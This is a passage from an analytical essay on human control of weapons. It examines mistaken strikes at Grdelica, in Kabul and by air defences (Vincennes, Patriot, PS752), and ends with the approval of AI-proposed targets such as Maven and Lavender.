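| The committee, if it accepted a critic's analysis of the video | Under 7 or 8 seconds |

Clark's figure starts when the crew *noticed* the train, while the others start when the train was *visible*. Both could therefore be roughly right, in which case the train was on the screen for about six seconds before anyone noticed it. This fits Clark's explanation that the crew member guiding the bomb was staring at the aim point in the middle of a screen that measured about five inches. Steering the bomb accurately took up attention that might otherwise have allowed the crew member to notice movement at the edge.

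Even if the crew had noticed the train at once, they might not have been able to divert the bomb. In seven seconds, they would have had to recognise the train, decide to abandon the attack, choose a harmless place to send the bomb and move the aim point, and the bomb would still have needed time to turn. A crew that had chosen an empty patch of riverbank beforehand might have managed it. The committee thought the time very short, especially for someone in a fast aircraft who probably had several other tasks.

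A wider view would have left more time to intervene. A train at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres every second, so half a minute's warning requires a view of more than 800 metres of track. A camera in the nose of a bomb is badly suited to this because it shows less of the surroundings as the bomb nears its target. Amnesty argued that the attacking aircraft or another one could have flown over first to check for trains, and waited for this train to cross. Checking the timetable might also have helped, if trains still kept to it during the bombing, but both checks would have had to come before launch.

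### The second bomb

The committee does not say how many seconds passed before the second impact. Clark said that smoke and cloud covered the bridge by the time the bomb got close, and that the crew recognised the train only at the last instant. In what he called "an uncanny accident", the train had slid forward after the first hit.

But the crew could have prevented this strike without having to stop a bomb in flight. They knew they had hit a train, and they could have decided not to launch again while they circled back. Nobody has published how long that took, but a lack of time doesn't explain the decision to launch. Clark's explanation was that the pilot "believed he still had to accomplish his mission".

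Clark's account suggests that the crew expected the far end of the bridge to be clear. He called the bridge relatively long, but the committee used an estimate of 50 metres, which is shorter than a train of four or five carriages. Even if the wreck had stayed where it was, injured passengers and anyone climbing out to help them would have been within 50 metres of the second aim point.

Amnesty concluded that the duty to cancel or suspend required the crew to stop, unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely deaths. NATO had not argued that it was, and this would have been hard to argue because the bridge would still have been there the next day. Waiting would have meant another flight over defended territory and leaving a supply route open a little longer. Both count in deciding what is feasible, but neither seems very important compared with the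 lives of a trainload of passengers. When Amnesty's delegates raised the second bomb in Brussels, NATO officials said they hadn't known about it.

### How the committee judged the crew

The committee asked whether there was credible evidence of a crime that called for an investigation, not whether the crew had shown due diligence. It held that the crime of unlawful attack requires intention or recklessness, and that simple negligence is not enough.

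The committee cleared the first attack fairly easily by that standard. The bridge was a legitimate military objective, the crosshairs had stayed on it throughout, and the person guiding the bomb had failed to recognise the train in the very short time available. The committee considered whether that person was the pilot or the weapons officer in the back seat irrelevant.

The committee's members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in launching the second bomb, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. They also found no information that called for an inquiry into the crew's superiors. The report does not give either side's arguments about recklessness. It also leaves open whether the crew took every feasible precaution before the second launch, which is a separate question because a crew can violate Article 57 without being reckless.

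Elsewhere the committee described the duty to verify targets as "high but not absolute". Commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and have their forces use the technical means available, but commanders and aircrews keep some discretion over which means to use. It added that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases.

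That principle is sensible, but applying it requires the right percentage. NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties in the campaign, and Human Rights Watch documented 90 incidents in which civilians died, or about one for every 116 sorties. But on most of those sorties, the crew probably never saw a civilian near the target. To judge how well crews used their power to stop an attack, one would need to know what share of attacks they broke off when civilians came into view. The committee's report does not give that figure.

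### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport. Three days earlier, a bombing at one of its gates had killed 13 American service members and, according to the Pentagon's fact sheet *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021), at least 170 Afghan civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing published by the command (2021) that commanders then received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks in 36 hours. Some of it conflicted, but one recurring detail was that the Afghan branch of Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla.

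At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived at a compound that American analysts linked to the group and were watching with as many as six Reaper drones. The strike cell, the team controlling the attack, followed the car from then on. The men in it collected bags, stopped at another compound and unloaded jugs. At about the same time, a separate intelligence report indicated that one of the group's cell leaders was dropping off supplies in Kabul. In the afternoon the team saw men loading the boot with what it took to be explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and a man whom the team took for an accomplice walked up to it.

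A missile hit the car at 4:53. To protect bystanders, the team had chosen a moment when the car was stationary and had set the missile to explode inside it. The strike killed three men and seven children. McKenzie later acknowledged that the car probably had nothing to do with Islamic State, and that the compound where the men unloaded the jugs included the office of an aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International.

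McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", yet also said that his forces had been under extreme time pressure. They watched the car for eight hours, which is too short to establish what the military calls a pattern of life, meaning the ordinary routine of the people in it. A week of watching would suggest that someone who travels to an aid office every day works there.

The attackers misidentified the car and also wrongly believed that the courtyard held no civilians. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reported that investigators found a child that nobody had noticed at the time in the footage from two minutes before launch. Two minutes is many times longer than the Grdelica crew had. The child's presence would have required a new proportionality assessment even if the car had been full of explosives. The child may have been hard to see,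 however; The Hill's *Declassified videos show US drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians* notes that the images are at times difficult to make out.

### How watching can strengthen a mistake

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, reviewed the strike. According to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), his team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. Said attributed the mistake to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns".

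Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret unclear evidence as support. Unlike automation bias, it can occur without a machine. In Kabul, the team formed its belief from intelligence reports and the car's first stop, then interpreted hours of ambiguous video in light of that belief.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen to careful people. Suppose that at nine in the morning there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that this is the Corolla in the warnings. The team then sees men loading containers. If aid workers are as likely to do that as bombers, the chance should stay at 5% however often the team sees it. But someone who already suspects a bomb may feel that bombers are twice as likely as aid workers to do it. After six sightings, the odds have doubled six times, to 64 to 19, and the watcher is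 77% sure. In the same way, another eight hours of the same video might have made the team more confident without making it more accurate.

The team needed independent information that could have counted against its belief, such as who used the building where the men unloaded the jugs. The intelligence about a cell leader dropping off supplies came from outside the video, but it supported the mistaken belief because it happened to match what the car was doing at the time.

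Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the support teams operating the aircraft could add context for the strike cell only through a secure chat. This left them poorly placed to raise doubts, because a typed message is easy to overlook in the last minutes before a strike, and a hesitant observer may not bother to send one.

The belief also persisted for a while after the strike. The team took the large fireball as a sign of explosives in the car, but the later investigation found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. According to a Common Dreams account of a Central Command investigation, parts of which *The New York Times* obtained, military analysts saw possible civilian casualties within minutes. Hours later, officials were still claiming that there were no indications of any.

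### "Honest mistake" as a legal conclusion

Said found no breach of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. He called the strike an honest mistake. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved".

An honest mistake about a target does not automatically breach the rules on precautions, and the strike cell has a reasonable defence. It had received dozens of warnings, knew of a recent massacre, and suspected that a car bomb was a few minutes' drive from a crowded airport. It also looked for bystanders and chose the weapon setting and the moment of the strike with them in mind.

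But a finding that no individual was criminally negligent doesn't settle whether the state did everything feasible. If many people each made a small error that the procedure failed to catch, the procedure needs examining. Said also focused on procedure, recommending measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how teams check for civilians before they strike. None of these sounds impracticable. For example, when a team is following a car for eight hours, giving one analyst the job of arguing that it is not a legitimate target would take very little extra effort.

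A recommendation made afterwards does not prove that the earlier procedure was unlawful, because armies should learn from their mistakes. But if the military already knew that strike teams were prone to this error and had changed nothing, its position would resemble that of the army whose exercises show that operators approve nearly everything.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because the full report is still classified. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* complained that the public received only a single page. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objected to Said's repeated advice not to draw wider conclusions from a "very unique" event, and argued that his own account raised serious doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme.

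### Too little time, or the wrong belief

*Mistakes in War* (2024), which examines civilian deaths in American counterterrorism strikes, deals separately with misidentified targets, undetected civilians, and civilians who entered the area after the weapon's release. The first bomb at Grdelica falls into the third category. The crew had identified the bridge correctly but had hardly any time left to act when the danger to civilians appeared. The Kabul strike involved both a misidentified car and undetected children.

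The remedies also differ. More time, a slower weapon or a wider camera view might have saved the people on the train from the first bomb. In Kabul the team already had time, drones and a stationary target. It needed a reason to doubt what it was seeing, and another person to watch the courtyard who was not busy with the car. The second bomb at Grdelica is closer to the Kabul strike than to the first bomb in this respect, because the crew knew about the train and had time to hold back but kept to the plan.

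### Attacks that people did stop

The public record of live control consists mainly of failures. When a crew breaks off an attack or steers a bomb into an empty field, nobody dies, so there is usually no inquiry or press conference. Nobody outside the armed forces can therefore say how often crews succeed, and these disasters do not show that live control seldom works.

Real-time control partly succeeded two days after Grdelica, but far too late for many people. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo that pilots took for a Serbian military convoy. Many were tractors carrying refugees, and about 70 to 75 civilians died. According to the ICTY committee's reconstruction, the first bomb fell at about 11:10. At around 12:40 someone raised a doubt, because Serbian forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. At around 13:00 an order suspended the attacks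 until the target could be verified.

The committee gave the aircrews credit for this and said that the attack stopped as soon as anyone suspected that civilians were present. But its own timeline shows about twenty minutes between the doubt and the order to stop, and one F-16 dropping three bombs between 12:35 and 12:45. The order did end the attack, and the doubt that led to it came from knowing how the enemy normally moved. The team in Kabul lacked that kind of independent information.

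NATO also maintained that the vehicles had looked military to pilots looking with the naked eye from 15,000 feet, although they looked like tractors on the cockpit video. Someone checking the video while the pilot looked out of the window might have caught the error an hour earlier. Afterwards, NATO told its crews not to attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones. NATO officials told Amnesty International that the alliance had also lifted the 15,000-foot minimum altitude after Djakovica and a later attack on a bridge at Varvarin.

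Stopping a weapon after release is harder, but it is possible with the right equipment. According to the World Socialist Web Site, the weapons officer in an F-15E could stop or divert the kind of bomb used at Grdelica. NATO argued that the crew had no time to do so, not that the bomb could not be steered. With a laser-guided bomb, the crew can move the laser spot from the target to open ground, and the bomb will follow if it still has enough height and speed to turn. This safeguard is most useful when a vehicle such as a train or bus arrives at the last moment. It would not have helped in Kabul, where nobody knew there was a reason to divert the weapon.

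### Larry Lewis on why civilians die

Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), has spent years studying civilian casualties for the American military. In an interview for PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, he argued that such incidents have systemic causes. The military has processes for protecting civilians, but in his view they rest on unstated assumptions and have flaws that repeatedly produce the same patterns.

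CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years. Each involved at least one of 12 pathways to harm. The list of pathways is useful because it breaks "human error" down into specific problems that an army can work on.

One of these problems is *misassociation*, or attaching correct information to the wrong place or person. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) gives the example of a pilot who connected information about a threat with a location where there were civilians and friendly troops, and attacked it. Kabul looks like a similar case. A white Corolla somewhere in the city may well have been part of a plot, but the team attached the warning to a different one, and a sharper picture of that car would not have corrected the mistake.

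Lewis and Ilachinski ask whether artificial intelligence could help prevent such errors. Software that marks every human shape in a video might have drawn attention to the child in the courtyard, though it would also raise false alarms. It would have helped much less in establishing whose car it was.

Drones can usually watch a target for much longer than fighter aircraft can. Common Dreams (2013) reported on Lewis's best-known finding, which came from military data on Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011. Drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause civilian casualties than strikes by crewed aircraft, or roughly ten times as likely. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that long observation alone makes a strike safe. It does not prove that drones caused the difference, since commanders may have sent them against harder targets or into more crowded places.

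The evidence on changes in orders and procedures is more encouraging. Commanders of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan issued directives that restricted when troops could use force. *Recounting the Dead*, an analysis of the casualties that force caused, cites studies in which civilian casualties from air attacks fell after 2010. Casualties from "escalation of force" incidents, in which soldiers fire at someone approaching who seems to be a threat, dropped by 50% after the directives. The analysis calls this evidence preliminary, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in the fighting. Even so, a 50% drop is large for a change in orders, and it did not depend on better cameras.

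## Air defence: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot in 2003

The American crews at Grdelica and Kabul could see their targets on video, but people who supervise air defences usually see only a symbol on a screen with a few numbers beside it. They may have a minute or less to decide what the symbol represents.

### How a supervised air-defence system works

When a radar detects something in the air, a computer opens a *track*, a running record of the object's position, altitude, speed and course. The system also sends a coded radio question, which a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. This is called *identification friend or foe* (IFF). A correct answer to an encrypted military question shows that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer does not show that it is hostile, because an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder would also fail to give that answer.

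Next, software or an operator classifies the track by comparing it with stored criteria, such as the speed and dive angle of a certain missile. If the track fits, the system either recommends firing and waits for approval or, in automatic mode, fires unless someone vetoes it. The same ship can use both arrangements. On the American cruiser USS Vincennes, the captain turned a key to fire the long-range missiles, while one of the close-range guns was in automatic mode with a hold on its fire.

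The time a crew has to decide depends on how early the radar detects a missile and how long classification and interception take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar detects a missile 100 seconds before impact. The computer needs 15 seconds to classify it, and the interceptor must launch at least 35 seconds before impact, so the crew have 50 seconds to decide. If hills hide the missile for the first 40 of those 100 seconds, the crew have 10 seconds to decide.

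Almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a supervisor of this kind. The ICRC notes that many are fixed in place and that some armies put up barriers to keep civilians out of the area. The supervisor's job is fairly easy under those conditions, because a small object flying fast towards a warship is very unlikely to be civilian. But barriers cannot keep civilian aircraft out of an air route. In one week of July 1988, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the air traffic control centre in Oman, beside waters where American warships were on alert for attack.

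### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

The Vincennes's Aegis combat system, which combines a powerful radar with computers and displays, recorded what the ship's sensors picked up. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared those recordings with the crew's testimony in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

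The radar detected the airliner at 10:17 local time, 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". At about 10:20, another operator reported a military transponder code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. A minute later, the crew told the admiral commanding the task force that an F-14 was approaching and that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The admiral agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he couldn't check the identification, and his approval added no independent information to the decision.

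Captain William Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He gave the order to fire at 10:24, when it was about 10 miles away. This was seven minutes after the radar first detected the aircraft and a little under four minutes after Rogers first heard of a possible threat. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, said Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

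The crew's picture of the aircraft was wrong in almost every respect that mattered:

| | Ship's data tapes | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Civil code throughout | Military code of an F-14 |
| Altitude near launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed near launch | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the civil air corridor | Veering into an attack position |

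The false transponder code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. The operator who reported it was using a device that picked up replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the airliner moved. He left it set near the airport for almost 90 seconds, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the military aircraft's signal to the ship. The main combat system never linked a military code to the airliner.

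The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The large screens in the control room showed each aircraft's position but not its altitude, so the crew had to read altitudes from smaller displays at their own consoles. In the last half-minute before the decision, the man responsible for passing on information about tracks began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his display would have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought the man might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Some witnesses also mixed later events into their testimony. The airliner did descend through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

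The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking it, although the correct altitude was available on the console in front of him. He later explained that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. This failure differs from automation bias because he trusted his colleagues over the machine.

### The doubts that led nowhere

At about 10:21, one officer jumped up and told the captain and his adviser that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to show he had heard. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that anyone then looked for evidence to settle the point.

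Another American warship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away. Some of its crew took the aircraft for a regular airliner carrying pilgrims. Its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat after considering its course, the lack of radar signals from it, what F-14s could do against ships, and past experience. His decision was easier because the airliner was going to pass his ship, whereas it was flying almost straight at the Vincennes. Still, the Sides was under Rogers's command by then, and a short radio exchange could have given him a second opinion from a crew who weren't in a gun battle.

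The crew also had a civil timetable, and the operator who later reported the military code checked it when the track first appeared. Flight 655 was due to leave at 9:50 and took off 27 minutes late. The Islamic Republic of Iran (1990), in its case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, argued that the flight was due to be in the air until 10:45, and that no other airliner was scheduled to fly from Bandar Abbas across the Gulf so early that morning. This seems a fair point, since a late departure is a weak reason to rule out an airliner, especially when the scheduled one has not yet flown past.

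Rogers and his officers gave great weight to the aircraft's silence. The UN's civil aviation agency found that American ships had sent seven warnings on a military frequency that the airliner had no equipment to receive, and four on a civil distress frequency that its pilots were supposed to monitor (UPI, 1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, only one warning was specifically coded for this aircraft, and the Vincennes had no means of hearing the pilots talk to air traffic control. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with two control centres to monitor the distress frequency. If so, an airline pilot was almost as likely to stay silent as an attacker, and the silence should have had very little effect on the crew's judgement.

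More time to intervene might not have helped by itself. Rogers held fire while the airliner closed from 20 miles to 10, which gave his crew roughly another minute and a half at its speed of a little over six miles a minute. During that time the crew became more certain of their mistaken identification. Conditions on the ship also made it hard to think. A gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Rogers was giving most of his attention to the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger.

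### Whether reading the altitude correctly would have saved the flight

Fogarty found no negligence and held that Rogers had acted prudently on what he had been told. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. Two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude had mattered. Crist wrote that the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this information alone had been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and that Rogers was entitled to treat it as a threat until someone proved otherwise.

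The evidence doesn't settle whether Crist or Crowe is right. On Crist's account, a glance at the display could have saved 290 people. Crowe saw a more serious problem in the presumption of hostility, which left an airliner's crew to prove they were harmless when they didn't know anyone was questioning them. Rogers had already held fire once because a sign of hostility was missing, so he might have held fire again if his adviser had told him that the aircraft was climbing. But Iranian aircraft could carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, and he was running out of time.

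Crowe also defended the crew by arguing that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle. That is true, but in his own review he asks air-warfare officers to confirm important reports that arrive just before the captain fires, and gives a descending altitude as an example. The adviser could have checked the altitude on the screen in front of him in a second or two. Fogarty judged the firing by the Navy's rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire, and did not ask whether the crew had taken every feasible precaution. The rules on precautions also cover defensive fire, because Additional Protocol I defines "attacks" as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". If the crew had to take every feasible precaution, the failure to check the altitude is difficult to excuse.

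Iran objected that the civil aviation investigators had relied heavily on the American report, which has hundreds of deletions, and that they could not corroborate most of it. This is a good reason for caution about the naval battle and Iran's allegation that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters. It matters less for the altitude, since the Navy's own tapes contradicted its crew, and people on the Sides also remembered the aircraft climbing. The tapes also contradicted Crowe. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that he had at first announced that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor.

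### The Patriot and the Tornado

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer, and launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

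According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. The mistake began in the software, whose criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover those from all over the world. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. A simpler, unencrypted IFF mode might have given the Patriot battery a second chance to identify the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

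The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little focus on recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had the authority to wait but very little reason to, because everything on their screen indicated a threat.

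The crew also had little outside information. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both cases. Its full report is classified, and the public summary gives little detail about the second case. The report also covers a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy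 one.

### Why trusting the system was bad advice in 2003

The Defense Science Board described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and said it would suit heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of war in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognises every ballistic missile but also mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. Over the 41,000 flights, it raises about 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so an alarm is correct only 18% of the time. If the enemy had fired 500 missiles during the same number of flights, 92% of the alarms would have been correct. With the same software, a crew who trust every alarm will therefore have a far larger share of friendly aircraft among their targets in the first war than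 in the second. The real error rate must have been much lower, or there would probably have been many more shootdowns. But even one false alarm in 10,000 flights would mean about four mistakes for every nine missiles.

The same protocol also had benefits. The Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Commanders were worried about chemical warheads. A crew that spent 30 seconds questioning every alarm would have put the people under those missiles at greater risk.

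SpaceNews took the Board's summary to mean that the Patriots had too much autonomy and their operators too small a role. This is only partly right for the Tornado, because people decided to launch. More formal authority for the same crew would have changed little unless they also had better information and different training. The Board seems to have understood this, since it said that greater operator control would require changes to the software, displays and training.

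The three people who died in the two shootdowns were all allied aircrew. The rules on precautions protect civilians, so an army does not breach them merely by shooting down its own side's jets by mistake. The cases still provide useful indirect evidence about the risk to civilians. The Patriot crew fired at the Tornado because its descent fitted a broad profile and it didn't answer, not because it was a military aircraft. An airliner coming in to land might fit such a profile too, and it cannot answer an encrypted military query even when all its equipment works. But airliners send a civil code and usually avoid war zones, so these two shootdowns don't show how often a Patriot would endanger civilians.

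The Vincennes and the Patriot also make it hard to write a simple rule about whether to trust the system or the people around it. The officers on the Vincennes might have spared the airliner if they had believed the numbers in their system over what their colleagues told them. The Patriot crew believed their system, and it was wrong. Both crews lacked a quick check against a different source, such as the captain of the Sides or a headquarters that knew which aircraft were returning.

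### Better identification, stricter firing rules or more supervision

After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF device follow the selected aircraft automatically. He wanted live missile exercises to include drones that flew like airliners. He also proposed keeping airliners and warships apart by redrawing the air routes and having flights climb to 25,000 feet before they crossed the Gulf. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) attributed the disaster partly to "errors in identification" and called for better coordination between civil and military authorities. Its decisions appear in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992).

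After a Patriot shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command called for an identification friend or foe (IFF) check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004, the Ministry of Defence was putting the British recommendations into effect. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to fix the encrypted IFF mode, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft and give operators more control.

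None of these inquiries measured how much each change reduced the risk, so any ranking must rest on what would probably have happened to a particular aircraft. The British board's wording supports a rough order for the Tornado. Reliable identification ranks first, because a working encrypted IFF *would* have prevented the engagement. A rule that made the crew wait ranks second, because waiting would *probably* have led the software to reclassify the aircraft. A better-informed supervisor ranks third, because a better view of the airspace would have made the crew *more likely* to recognise it.

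Flight 655 sent the correct civil code from take-off until the missile hit it. But Crowe explained that an attacker could send a civil code as a disguise, and the Americans had seen Iranian military aircraft use civil codes and follow civil routes. Separate routes and altitudes, or a radio that let the ship listen to air traffic control, would probably have protected the passengers better than the code did. These measures work before a captain has to decide anything, but they require cooperation between governments that may be hostile to each other.

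Stricter firing rules make a warship less likely to shoot down an airliner but leave it more exposed to attack. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, the Navy told its captains more clearly that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. That made another such attack less likely, but it also made it more likely that a ship would shoot down an airliner. Better identification can reduce both dangers, and so can a supervisor who brings in information that the system lacks.

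The United States had good reason to fix its IFF before the invasion of Iraq. Many training exercises had already shown that the IFF performed poorly, so the Defense Science Board said the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to repair it. If the victims had been civilians, the failure to fix a known fault would have been strong evidence of a lack of due diligence. Repairing the IFF years before the launch would have been the most useful precaution, and the crew could not make up for its absence in one minute at a screen.

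### Tehran, January 2020

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who run international flights, quotes Iran's account of the launch. An operator classified the airliner as a threat, tried to contact a coordination centre, got no response and fired anyway. Under the unit's procedures, an operator who cannot reach the centre may not fire without an order.

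The unit therefore had a stricter rule than the Patriot crew, who were allowed to fire in self-defence even though their communications were poor. The rule was sensible because it made holding fire the default when the operator was cut off, but it worked only if an operator who believed he was under attack obeyed it. A technical lock that required a command from the centre could have enforced the rule, but an enemy could then have disarmed the battery by jamming the link. This account comes from Iran, the state responsible, and places much of the blame on one operator. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected a response, yet it left its airspace open to airliners. Closing it for the night would have protected the passengers whatever the operator did.

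## Gaza and Iran: people approving targets proposed by software

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery had only minutes to decide, because they believed something was about to hit them. Officers who approve targets from a list seldom face that kind of deadline. They usually decide before the attack begins, and their own army strongly influences how long they spend on each target.

### From the database to the launch

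The American military's main decision-support system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Such systems propose or rank targets for people, who then decide. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also flags objects of interest. Human analysts are still responsible for checking its labels, which Maven lets them do quickly, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. The military first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, when American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, as Airwars recounts.

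Many proposed targets come from older lists. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry current. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance during planning for the 2026 war with Iran. Under the usual procedure, legal advisers review each nominated target and a commander, typically a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers look at the list again 24 to 48 hours before a strike (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026).

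Approving a target proposed by software is not real-time control, because the approver has often finished before anyone launches a weapon. But whoever supervises the attack relies on the approved label. If a building is wrongly marked "naval facility", a supervisor who sees a missile heading for it has no reason to stop the attack, so the approval may be the last chance for a person to catch the mistake.

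An approver can also follow the procedure without checking the target. A complete file, a lawyer's signature and coordinates that match the entry are not evidence of what the building is now. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, said during the Iran war that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Even if that were true of every strike, it would not show that any of those humans had checked the target.

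### Lavender and the Gospel

Much of what the public knows about Israel's systems comes from the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. In April 2024, they published an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham with accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had used AI to generate targets in Gaza.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings. An earlier investigation by +972 Magazine described it as producing targets "almost automatically", and The Conversation put its output at up to 100 targets a day. Lavender, which marks people, gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, according to the magazine's sources. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and the army relied on it almost completely, according to +972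 Magazine's *'Lavender'*. Another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked person came home, often to their family.

According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male. Officers worked this way even though they knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

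The Israeli military disputes this picture. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement to *The Guardian*, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The military also says it chooses munitions on operational and humanitarian grounds, according to Sumability's news digest, *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military's statement did not deny that Lavender exists.

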